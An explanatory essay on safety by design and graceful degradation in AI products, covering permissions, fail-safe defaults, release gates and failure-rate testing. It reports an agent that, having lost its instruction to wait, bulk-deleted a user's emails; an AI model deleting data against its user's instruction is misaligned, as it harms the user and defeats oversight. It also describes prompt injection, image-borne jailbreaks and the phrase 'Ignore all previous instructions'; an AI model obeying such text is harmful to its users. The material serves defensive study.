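# Safety by Design and Graceful Degradation in AI Products, and the Competitive Pressure Against Them

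## What safety by design and graceful degradation mean

Safety by design and graceful degradation are two norms for making products that can do harm when they go wrong. Safety by design means that a company identifies foreseeable harms and builds protections against them into a product before release. Graceful degradation means that when part of the product fails anyway, or a request turns out to be too risky, the product loses some of its function in a planned and limited way. Both norms are older than today's AI, and much of their content comes from security engineering. They now apply to chatbots and to agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a flight or answering mail. Both norms require work that a company must pay for before the product earns anything, so a company racing its rivals to market has a reason to cut that work short.

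Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, calls its policy for online platforms "Safety by Design". In *Safety by design*, the Commissioner wants platforms to embed safety "at the outset, and before released to market". A central principle is that the burden of safety should never fall solely on the user. *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, contrasts the policy with retrofitting safeguards after something has gone wrong. The doubt in that title is fair for AI, because a company can design only against harms it thinks of, and some failures will get past it.

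Graceful degradation concerns how a system behaves when something fails. The US standards agency NIST, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), calls an AI system resilient if it can withstand unexpected events, or if it can maintain its functions through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary".

### The model and the product

The norms make sense only if we distinguish the model from the product, which people often treat as one thing, "an AI". In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that official definitions are often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about the boundary between model and system. They propose defining a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture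 that uses them. They define a system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from the world and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these to any other parts.

They count an element as part of the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions a company gives the model, does not consist of trained parameters, and neither does a database the model consults. Filters on inputs and outputs are a borderline case, because some consist of hand-written rules and others are themselves trained models. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act similarly counts a model as an AI system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission accordingly treats a typical agent as a system.

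A product also includes the permissions a user grants, the monitoring the company runs, and the staff who step in when something breaks.

In an AI assistant that can read and send a user's email, the model takes in text and produces text, but cannot send anything itself. When its output contains a request to send a message, other software in the product reads the request, checks whether the user has granted the necessary permission, and passes the message to the mail server. Better training will improve the model's judgement about what to write and to whom. But the product's designers decide which mailbox permissions to ask for, what has to happen before a requested message is sent, and who can stop the process, so the same model can be part of a carefully or recklessly designed assistant.

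Courts have had to draw this distinction too. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of an application called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added had elicited the obscene output.

### Safety by design in the email assistant

The designers of the assistant would begin by listing what could go wrong. It might send a confidential file to the wrong Anna, or delete mail that the user needed. An incoming message might contain hidden instructions that the model follows as if they came from the user, an attack called prompt injection. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attack. Under that distinction, sending the file to the wrong Anna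 is a safety problem and prompt injection is a security problem. The list needs both, since an accident and an attack can both result in the assistant sending a message it should not have sent.

The steps for dealing with each item have a natural order, which the EU's AI Act makes law for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 9*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, a provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then put controls on the risks that remain, and finally provide information and training to the people who deploy the system. These duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and an ordinary email assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk class, but the order is useful anyway.

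One way to eliminate a risk is to leave out the capability that creates it. Anthropic's Claude could search and help manage a Gmail inbox for quite some time before it could send emails, as 9to5Google noted in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. Until then, there was no risk of Claude sending an email to the wrong person. The version of Claude that operates a web browser is still not allowed to permanently delete emails or make purchases, whatever the user's settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

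Once the assistant can send messages, the designers need controls. The simplest is to require the user's approval for each message. Another is a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or outputs and flags dangerous ones. The classifier will sometimes miss something dangerous, such as a stolen password file. It will also flag some harmless requests as dangerous, such as a user sending her own bank details to her accountant. These errors are called false positives. Tuning the classifier to miss less usually means more false positives, so the designers have to choose a balance between the two.

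They must also decide which protections are on when the user first opens the product. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partner agencies call a product "secure by default" if it is secure to use with little or no configuration. Users must act to weaken its protections. Claude's email connection mostly fits this definition. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, unless the user is in a setting called Auto mode. In Auto mode, an automated check replaces the question, and Anthropic warns that this check can miss risky actions.

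The browser version is harder to classify. In one of its side panels, Auto is the default, so the user gets the automated check without doing anything but has to change a setting to approve each step. In the same guide, Anthropic advises people to stay close or consider switching to manual approval for work with real consequences, such as messages sent in the user's name. So for email, the company's advice is more cautious than its default, and the user has to watch the work or change the setting to follow it. Anthropic reports that outside security experts tried to get dangerous actions past the check before release, but the guide gives no error rates.

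The last piece of safety by design is a release gate, a point at which the product may not ship unless it meets stated safety conditions. Article 9 comes close to requiring one, since providers must test a high-risk system before it reaches the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. The makers of the email assistant might decide in March that the send function will not ship in June if more than one test message in 10,000 goes to the wrong recipient. If they waited until June to set the threshold, with the test results and the launch date both in view, they would be tempted to pick one that the product already meets.

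### An assistant without the protections

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave the autonomous agent OpenClaw access to her inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, which drew on Yue's posts, the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent compresses its record of a long session so that it can continue. The instruction to wait was lost in the compression, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted the agent and killed its processes.

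Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central reported that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford saying that it deleted the entire inbox. Yue diagnosed the cause herself and was unsure whether other instructions had played a part.

On her account, though, the only thing stopping the agent from using the delete function was a sentence in the model's working text. When that sentence disappeared, the deletions went ahead. Engineers call this failing open, meaning that the system allows an action when something fails. A system that fails closed would block the action instead. Here, the mail software would have required a recorded approval for each deletion, so losing the sentence would not have let the agent delete anything without approval. The agent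 later wrote the rule into its memory, but that is still text for the model to follow and does not block the delete function. The test inbox had also created false confidence because it was too small to trigger compaction.

### Graceful degradation in the email assistant

Suppose the careful assistant's safeguard classifier stops responding after release. If the product fails open, it sends mail unchecked and the user notices nothing. If it fails closed, it sends no mail, which is safer but, without a fallback, leaves the user without the service she wanted. Graceful degradation adds that fallback, a simpler, weaker or human-run service that takes over when the main one fails or the company withholds it. Here the assistant could keep reading and summarising mail, save its replies as drafts, and tell the user to send them herself.

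Different faults call for different losses. A plan for the assistant might look like this:

| What goes wrong | What the assistant stops doing | What the user still has |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier does not respond | Sending | Summaries, and drafts to send by hand |
| The classifier blocks several messages in a row | Sending without approval | Sending, one approved message at a time |
| The inbox is too large to process at once | Archiving and deleting | Suggestions for the part it has read, and a note of where it stopped |
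| The user presses stop | Everything | A list of which messages went out and which did not |

Anthropic's browser agent already has something like the second row. When its check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user, and if the blocks continue, it returns to asking permission for every step. The task can continue with less autonomy. OpenAI describes a related "watch mode" for its ChatGPT agent, in which the user must supervise the agent on certain sites, and cautions that its safeguards do not eliminate all risks. But *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside description in the AI Agent Index, reports that when the agent asks for feedback and the user gives none, it can in some cases proceed anyway. How an email assistant treats silence is an important design decision, because a user who is away from the computer has not approved the action.

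The last row of the table depends on the idea of a safe state, a condition in which a system can stay without causing further harm. FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, takes its definition from the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262: an operating mode, in case of a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk". The email assistant would be in a safe state if no send were half finished, every draft were saved, and its permission to send were switched off until the user restored it. *Article 14* of the EU Act calls for a stop button, or something similar, that brings a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state. Simply killing the process does not guarantee this. If the assistant is killed partway through sending 40 invitations, some guests will have been invited and others not, and the user will not know which.

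Failing closed can also be unsafe. If the assistant forwards a patient's messages to a nurse, a blocked message can do more harm than an unchecked one, so the fallback should be a person who reads the queue. *Article 15* of the Act allows for this by mentioning "backup or fail-safe plans" as a way to achieve robustness.

### What does not count as graceful degradation

A product degrades gracefully when it is designed to give up powers as it becomes less reliable and to notify the user when it does. Yue's agent became less reliable when it lost an instruction, which nobody had planned, but it kept all its powers.

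Refusal is narrower than graceful degradation. When a model declines to write a threatening email, the rest of the product works as before. Refusal is part of graceful degradation only if the design provides for what comes next, such as a milder draft or a handover to a person. Shutdown removes all function at once. It can be the right last step in a plan if the product stops in a safe state, but a product that can only respond to trouble by switching off has no degraded modes.

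### How the two norms depend on each other

Expected harm is roughly the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it causes. Safety by design mainly reduces the chance of failure, and graceful degradation mainly reduces the damage. For example, approval prompts make a runaway mailing less likely. If one happens anyway, a rule that stops sending after 20 messages in a minute limits it to 20 people instead of 2,000.

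The two norms overlap because engineers have to build the cut-off before anything fails. ISO 26262, as reproduced in Ansys's *ISO 26262 Definitions*, defines degradation as a "strategy for providing safety by design after the occurrence of failures". The drafts-only mode needs a switch in the permission system, a screen that explains it and its own tests, and engineers cannot improvise all of that when the classifier goes down.

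Designers also have to check that the backup will not fail together with the system it backs up. The standard's term for this is dependent failures, meaning failures whose joint probability is not the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose the assistant wrongly tries to send one message in 1,000, and the classifier misses one bad message in 100. If the two errors are independent, a bad message gets out once in 100,000. But if the classifier is closely related to the model it checks, a cleverly worded email may fool both, and for messages of that kind the true rate could be nearer one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the errors are independent, which is hard to verify for two AI systems that learned from similar data.

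*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, describes safe defaults and fail-safe modes as current approaches in products that people interact with. It presents how to design such systems to degrade gracefully as an open question.

### What the norms cost

All of this takes time and staff. Someone has to write the list of harms, run the tests before the gate, build fallback modes that most users will never see, and be on call when they switch on. A gate that works will sometimes delay a launch. The product also becomes a little less useful, since approval prompts interrupt people and false positives block legitimate work. Anthropic tells its customers that Auto mode, the automated alternative to approval prompts, uses more of their usage allowance than the other modes because of the extra checking.

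The workshop's participants thought that the AI industry gives safety a lower priority because its value is hard to monetise. They were largely academics making a case for public research funds, so they had some interest in saying this, but the email assistant shows how it could be true. The user sees the approval prompt every day but never sees the message it kept from going to the wrong Anna. A rival assistant without the prompt will look faster in a demonstration and can go on sale sooner.

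## How the two norms came from security engineering, and where the analogy fails

Computer engineers worked out most of the rules for the careful email assistant long before anyone could build one. The best-known list is in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial on how to stop users of a shared computer from reading or altering each other's data. Teachers still use it. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces, for a computer security course, the pages that set out the design principles.

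One of the eight principles is fail-safe defaults, under which the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argue that it makes a programmer's mistakes easier to catch. If the system uses a list of people to let in and the programmer leaves someone off, that person can't open her files, complains, and gets the list corrected. If it uses a list of people to keep out, the same omission lets the wrong person in and nobody complains. A later review, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, compares the principle to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

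Least privilege means every program and user gets only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that only summarises mail would have no permission to send any. Saltzer and Schroeder valued the rule mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it served safety as well as security from the start. Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. No software made such a check before a deletion in Summer Yue's inbox.

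Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles because nobody had a complete method for building a large general-purpose system without security flaws. Testers had attacked many systems and found ways into all of them. Saltzer and Schroeder attributed the difficulty to the requirement being a negative one. You can show that a payroll program works by running the payroll, but to show that no unauthorised person can read the payroll, you have to rule out every possible route, including those nobody has thought of.

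### Graceful degradation in fault-tolerant computing

Graceful degradation has a separate origin in fault-tolerant computing, the design of systems that keep working when some of their parts fail. These designs depend on a failure model, an assumption about what can go wrong and usually how many parts can fail at once. A database that keeps three copies of every record might be designed to return correct answers as long as no more than one copy is down. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions*, point out that these assumptions sometimes fail, and the system then departs from its specification or becomes completely unavailable. They proposed graceful degradation as a complement to fault tolerance, to handle failures beyond those the designers planned for.

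Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, had already given the idea a mathematical form. Their method attaches a specification to each set of constraints a program might satisfy. Adding constraints can only shrink what the program may do, so if S(C) is the set of behaviours permitted under constraints C, and D contains every constraint in C, then S(D) ⊆ S(C). While all the constraints hold, the program follows its preferred specification. When a crash or a broken network makes some of them impossible to satisfy, the program falls back to a weaker specification, which permits extra behaviours that are "undesired but tolerated". Because constraints can fail separately or together, the specifications form a branching structure called a lattice.

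One of Herlihy and Wing's examples is a queue. Normally a program takes the item that has waited longest. If another program has locked that item, the program may take the oldest unlocked one instead. Items then leave out of order, which is not the preferred behaviour, but work continues. Herlihy and Wing applied the same method to security breaches, such as a program acquiring unauthorised powers. The method requires someone to specify in advance the preferred behaviour and each acceptable departure from it, which is easy enough for a queue.

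### Microsoft puts security into the schedule

Knowing the principles didn't make companies follow them. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. Gates wrote that the company had made its products more compelling by adding features, but that in future, when it had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". His example of good practice was a change to the Outlook email program that blocked email-borne viruses, but The Register said Microsoft had made it only after years of public humiliation.

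The memo led to a procedure that Microsoft could enforce. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes it. When planning began, a central security team assigned an adviser to the product. During design, the product team did threat modelling, which meant listing for each component what an attacker might want, which interfaces the attacker could use to reach it, how likely the harm was, and what would counter it. Programmers then ran tools that scan code for known kinds of error, and testers fed the software malformed inputs to see what broke. Two to six months before the software was finished, the central team conducted a Final Security Review.

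That review was a looser release gate than a fixed threshold, because Microsoft did not treat it as a simple pass or fail. Its independence still mattered, because people outside the group that built the product judged whether it was ready. According to Lipner and Howard, the review significantly affected the settings Windows Server 2003 shipped with. They wanted products to be secure by default because they assumed that some flaws would remain. If a feature that few people need is off, a flaw in it exposes fewer customers.

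The early results were good. In the two years after release, Microsoft issued one security bulletin for the web server in Windows Server 2003, and it was for a component that was not installed by default. But Microsoft was counting its own bulletins over a short period, and Lipner and Howard thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions.

### CISA asks the rest of the industry

CISA tried to spread the same habits by persuasion. It began its Secure by Design initiative in April 2023 to shift responsibility for security from users to manufacturers (CISA, 2024). It has compared the effort to car safety in the 1960s, when seatbelts and crumple zones saved more lives than responding to accidents did.

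CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* for companies followed in May 2024. Its seven goals include eliminating default passwords, making security updates easier to install, and reducing whole classes of flaw. Signers promise a good-faith effort over one year, but the pledge is voluntary, and CISA neither enforces it nor verifies what signers do. It covers business software, so a consumer email assistant would fall outside it.

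Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the initiative, resigned in April 2025 during cuts to the agency. By then, about 300 firms had signed its pledge, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). The initiative has not disappeared. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, a security vendor's article, counts 367 signers, and Jamison (2026), in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, quotes a CISA official who still tied new guidance to the initiative in July. In November, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, reported that Lord and Zabierek had started their own software safety organisation.

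Voluntary pledges have not been enough to eliminate well-known types of security flaw. CISA's August 2026 review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025 found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of known exploited flaws belong to types that have appeared on a standard list of the worst weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. Three of today's ten most common types fit a 2007 definition of "unforgivable". Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) adds that the agency did not explain why years of pledges had achieved so little. Rewriting a large program in a safer language can take years, and customers may never notice the difference.

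### The step to AI

In August 2023 CISA published a statement titled "Software must be secure by design, and artificial intelligence is no exception". That November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA, with partner agencies from other countries, issued *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The guidelines cover secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Much of their content, including threat modelling at the design stage and security testing before release, would have been familiar to Microsoft's security team in 2005. In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, and the European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on it that spring.

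Australia's eSafety Commissioner came to "safety by design" through online safety rather than security engineering. Its programme dates from 2018 and grew out of work on bullying, the sharing of intimate images and the sexual exploitation of children. A harasser on a social network doesn't need to break in, because he can use his own account and the messaging function as designed. Looking only for intruders would miss him, so the Commissioner asks what one ordinary user can do to another.

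An AI product needs both approaches. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses before others do. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Its members played scammers, but also people who had lost a relative or were thinking of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot would answer. They think it is probably worse for a model to produce harmful text for an innocent user than to produce the same text for an attacker.

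### What transfers well

Bullwinkel and colleagues tell designers to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that it will reveal any private information the input contains. In their example, a scammer uses prompt injection to make an email summariser show the user a malicious link.

Least privilege is useful here because it works even if no one knows why the model obeyed the attacker. If the summariser has no permission to send mail or open web pages, the attacker can at most show the user something misleading, and removing links to unfamiliar sites limits the attacker further. Safe defaults carry over to AI products for the same reason. The permission check on a mail server is ordinary code, and an engineer can inspect it much as she could have in 1975.

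Layered defences, which security engineers call defence in depth, also apply to AI products. The red team found that an AI service for processing video used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. The flaw was unrelated to the model, but an attacker could exploit it by uploading a specially made file that made the server contact internal systems. The service's engineers updated the tool and isolated it from the network so that the next flaw in it would do less damage.

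All these protections sit in the product around the model. The analogy gets into trouble when the thing that needs fixing is the model.

### No full specification

A conventional security flaw usually violates a rule that is easy to state, such as "Anna cannot read Ben's files". Nobody can write a comparable rule for every harmful reply a chatbot might give. The red team had this problem when it tested an image generator for gender bias. The testers gave it prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning gender, generated 50 images for each prompt, and labelled the people in them by hand. Suppose 40 of the 50 bosses had been men. Before a tester could report that as a bug, the company would have to decide, as a matter of policy, whether the right share is half, the share of men among real bosses, or something else.

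Bullwinkel and colleagues note that even when everyone agrees an output is harmful, testers may not know how often the prompt will produce it or which other prompts would do the same. Ordinary security flaws, by contrast, are usually reproducible and explainable.

This limits how much of Herlihy and Wing's method an AI company can borrow. The company can specify that the assistant loses the ability to send when its safeguard classifier fails, but it can't list all the replies the assistant should prefer, so it can't say exactly how far a given reply falls short.

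### No single line to change

Another of the 1975 principles is to keep the design simple and small. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that flaws in protection don't show up in normal use, so people have to find them by techniques such as reading the software line by line. A model's behaviour comes from an enormous number of trained values, and an engineer can't tell what the model will do by reading them.

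The red team tested a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers put the instructions on top of an image. In ordinary software, an engineer would add the missing check to the image path. Here the diagnosis was insufficient safety training, and the remedy is more training, but the new examples may not cover the next attack.

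*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the lack of a boundary between instructions and data. In languages such as C, an attacker who finds a memory bug can get the computer to treat data as commands. Language models have a similar weakness because they receive the company's instructions and the user's text as one string. From September 2022 to July 2024, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the system prompt on OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI then trained its models to give some instructions priority over others, but Williams-King and colleagues report that attackers could still exploit this weakness.

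An engineer can add a one-line filter for that exact phrase, but that is a change to the product, and an attacker can reword the request.

### Patches that reach too far, or not far enough

Ordinary software patches also break things, but an engineer can see which code a patch changes and rerun tests to check that the rest of the program still works as it should. Further training, by contrast, adjusts parameters that the model also uses for unrelated tasks. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a fix can introduce new risks, which is why they recommend alternating attack and repair. They give no example, so their paper is weak evidence for how often this happens.

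Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models their later training, including safety training, only in English, yet refusals and resistance to attack reportedly carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Williams-King and colleagues warn that a request in another language or in a simple encoding may get past training that didn't cover it. Both can be true for different models and languages, so an engineer has to test how far a fix extends.

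### The same capability helps and harms

Removing a memory bug from a program takes nothing away from honest customers, but a model's dangerous abilities are often the ones people pay for. When the red team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which makes them more helpful but may also make them easier to manipulate. In another operation, the testers got a leading model to accept a scammer's goals, then connected it to speech software so it could talk to a victim. A company that trained away the ability to persuade would also lose customers who want help with a job application.

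Conventional software has a milder version of this problem. Spammers took over a Windows service that could put small pop-up messages on other people's screens. Microsoft first switched the service off by default and then removed it from Windows Vista, as Howard recounts in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software*. That worked because the service was a separate component. A model has no separate component for persuasion that an engineer could delete, so the company has to restrict who may use the ability and for what, which it can no longer do once it has published the model's weights.

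### Raising the price of an attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the safety of an AI system through technical advances alone. They propose a goal from the economics of security instead, which is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Suppose a stolen mailbox is worth $500 to a thief, and tricking the assistant takes an hour of work worth $50. The thief profits unless defences make the attack take longer. At 20 hours, it would cost $1,000. They also cite a theoretical result that for any output to which a model gives a probability above zero, some sufficiently long prompt will produce it. On this view, safety training can make a bad output more expensive to obtain, but not impossible. When they wrote, in January 2025, most models cost little to attack.

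Their method for raising it is the break-fix cycle, in which testers attack the product, engineers fix the flaws the testers find, and the testers attack again. Microsoft repeated this cycle on its Phi-3 models.

The economic argument has gaps. An attacker who wants to cause harm for its own sake may not care how much an attack costs. Once someone has found a trick, others can copy it for almost nothing, and the red team itself observed that handmade attacks circulate widely on online forums. Making attacks more expensive also doesn't help the user in distress, because that user isn't attacking anything.

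The break-fix cycle also relies on a method that Microsoft's earlier security team trusted less than others. Lipner and Howard thought that penetration testing, or attacking a finished product, was a way to judge whether the product was ready but a poor way to make it secure. If a test found many flaws, they thought the company should redo the design and code reviews that should have caught them. A company can do this for the software around a model, but there is no equivalent code review for the model itself, so developers have to rely more on attacking and repairing it.

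### Does it matter that the work is never finished?

A natural reply is that ordinary software security was never complete either, and it still improved. Five years after Gates's memo, Howard wrote that zero vulnerabilities was unachievable and that the goal was to have fewer. In October 2003, Microsoft fixed a flaw in the web version of Outlook. The following March, outside researchers described a related kind of attack that had been unheard of when Microsoft made the fix, and the product needed another update. Even so, Microsoft's critical vulnerabilities fell in 2011 to their lowest level in five years, according to Dark Reading's *Making Windows Secure From The Ground Up*.

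Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, a memory bug that was common in the early 2000s and that they regard as largely mitigated, though not eliminated. But CISA's 2026 review still lists memory-safety failures among the avoidable errors behind much real-world exploitation. Williams-King and colleagues argue that decades of defensive patches had little success against such bugs, and that the lasting remedies are to prove the code correct or to write it in a language that rules them out. They look to research on models with built-in guarantees for a comparable remedy, and predict that attackers will keep winning until it arrives.

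So the reply is a good one for the permissions, defaults and isolation around the model, where engineers already know what to do and mostly need time and money, but for the model itself it is still a hope. Williams-King and colleagues cite estimates that ordinary professional code has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, while NASA got down to 0.01 on a program of 400,000 lines by spending about $30 million a year. NASA therefore spent about $75 a line each year and was left with about four bugs, where ordinary practice would leave at least 6,000. An AI company could spend as much on its model, but it would first need to know what counts as a bug in one.

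## Building safety into an AI product before release

An AI company can't write down every reply it wants from a model. It can decide before release which outcomes it has to prevent, and then build and test the product against those. Suppose a pharmacy wants a chat assistant that can renew repeat prescriptions. The work would go roughly like this:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
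| Hazard analysis | A description of the assistant, its users and the pharmacy's systems | A list of ways the assistant could contribute to harm |
| Safety requirements | That list | Rules that someone can test |
| Training data | The requirements and the available data | A model, and a record of what the developers left out |
| Defaults and permissions | The requirements and the model's known weaknesses | A list of what the assistant may do without asking |
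| Layered safeguards | The risks that remain | Checks on requests, replies and orders |
| Testing | The whole product and the requirements | Failure counts, with the number of trials |
| Release gate | The counts, and thresholds set earlier | A decision to ship, limit or hold back |
| Monitoring plan | The risks that the company is about to accept | Alarms, and the name of the person who acts on them |

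The monitoring plan is last in the table, but the gate should stay shut until the plan exists.

Few software companies work in this order. Most use Agile development, in which a team builds a rough version, shows it to customers and improves it in "sprints" that often last a week. *Reconciling Agile Development With AI Safety* (Kelts and Sharma, 2023) explains why this clashes with safety work. Assessing a product's impact requires knowing what the product is for, which keeps changing in Agile. Data checks delay training, and auditors need written records that Agile teams tend not to keep. Kelts and Sharma would keep Agile but put a trained specialist in each team and accept some delay and paperwork. At the pharmacy, whoever adds a "change my dose" button in week nine would have to reopen the hazard analysis from week one.

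### Hazard analysis on a small example

The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for systems whose accidents come from how their parts interact. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on Leveson's work to criticise AI developers, who they say test components, usually the model, and treat the results as evidence about the whole system. The paper distinguishes a loss, the harm itself, from a hazard, a system state that can lead to it.

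The analysts begin with the losses. At the pharmacy, the main one is harm to a patient from taking the wrong medicine or going without the right one. Two hazards could lead to this harm: the pharmacy sends out a medicine that no longer suits the patient, or the patient runs out of one she needs.

Next they draw who controls what. The patient asks the assistant, the assistant sends a "renew" command to the ordering system, and a pharmacist can stop the order. Information comes back through the patient's record. The analysts then take each command and ask about four ways it could be unsafe:

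| How "renew" could be unsafe | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends it when it shouldn't | The doctor stopped the medicine this morning | The ordering system rereads the record and rejects stopped medicines |
| The assistant fails to send it | The patient writes "my little blue ones are gone" and gets a general answer about pills | Unclear messages about medicines go to a pharmacist within an hour |
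| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The order goes out before the pharmacist approves a new dose | The ordering system holds the order until approval |
| It goes on too long or stops too soon | Monthly renewals continue after the date for a check-up | The ordering system refuses renewals after that date |

Finally, the analysts ask how each case could come about. In the first row, the assistant may have been using a copy of the record from the night before. The doctor's system recorded the change, the assistant understood the patient, and the ordering system placed the order it received. In an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each part could fail. They could easily miss this case, because no part has failed. Kroll and colleagues stress that many accidents happen without any part failing.

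Three of the four requirements belong in the ordering system, where an engineer can test them like any other code. The other depends on the model detecting when it has failed to interpret the input, which is much harder to guarantee.

### Data, defaults and layers

Choosing training data includes choosing what the model should learn to predict. Kroll and colleagues describe a US healthcare model that used patients' past costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spent far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were explicitly worried about bias but didn't see it in their choice to predict costs. If a hazard analysis had started from the loss, which was a sick patient getting no extra care, it would at least have raised the question whether cost measures sickness.

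The pharmacy's designers would set the assistant's defaults and permissions so that it could read only the signed-in patient's record, and could renew prescriptions but not change doses. Layered checks would then address the remaining risks. One could scan the patient's messages for signs of an overdose, another could scan the replies for invented dosages, and the ordering system would apply its own rules regardless of what the model wrote.

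If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without most of these layers. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, recommends that developers of open models embed safety features that users can't easily remove. It also recommends testing before release whether further training could undo those features. After release, the developer effectively can't withdraw what others have built on the weights.

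### How many tests are enough?

If testers run n independent trials of a system whose true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, their upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

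Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. At that rate, a chatbot that has a million conversations a day would still fail in 10 of them. The true rate may be much lower, but 300,000 trials are too few to show that.

If one trial fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, so supporting the same claim takes roughly 474,000 trials. If the developers then retrain the model to fix the failure, they will be shipping a different model from the one they tested, so strictly speaking they have to restart the count from zero.

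The testers also have to notice the failures. Few companies will pay people to read 300,000 transcripts, so another AI model will probably grade most of them. If the grader catches only half of the failures, a test that finds none supports a bound of 6/n, and the testers need 600,000 trials for the same assurance.

### Test prompts are not a sample of real use

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and are a random sample of the conversations users will have with the product, but usually neither assumption is true.

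Google's child-safety testing shows how much the independence of test responses matters. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) states that Google developed over 19,000 adversarial prompts and that its tests in 2024 covered more than 700,000 model responses. If every response had been clean and all 700,000 were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 233,000. But if responses to the same prompt nearly always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 19,000 trials, and the bound would be about one in 6,300.

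The mix of test conversations matters too. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a user in a mental health crisis, and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one in 50 of those. With a million conversations a day, that makes 20 dangerous answers a day. If the testers wrote no such prompts, they could run 300,000 trials without seeing a dangerous answer and conclude, with 95% confidence, that there would be fewer than 10 a day.

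Testing can also overstate how often a product will fail in ordinary use, because people whose job is to break it will see more failures than customers do. But it can understate the risk from attackers, who don't choose prompts at random. A trick that testers would find once in a million tries may work every time for someone who copied it from a forum.

A company can sample conversations from an earlier product, with its users' permission, which is better than inventing them. But the sample won't include anything people do only once the new feature exists. The 3/n bound is valid for the kind of prompts the testers used, and applying it to customers' prompts requires a separate argument about how similar they are to the testers' prompts.

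### The release gate and the plan for afterwards

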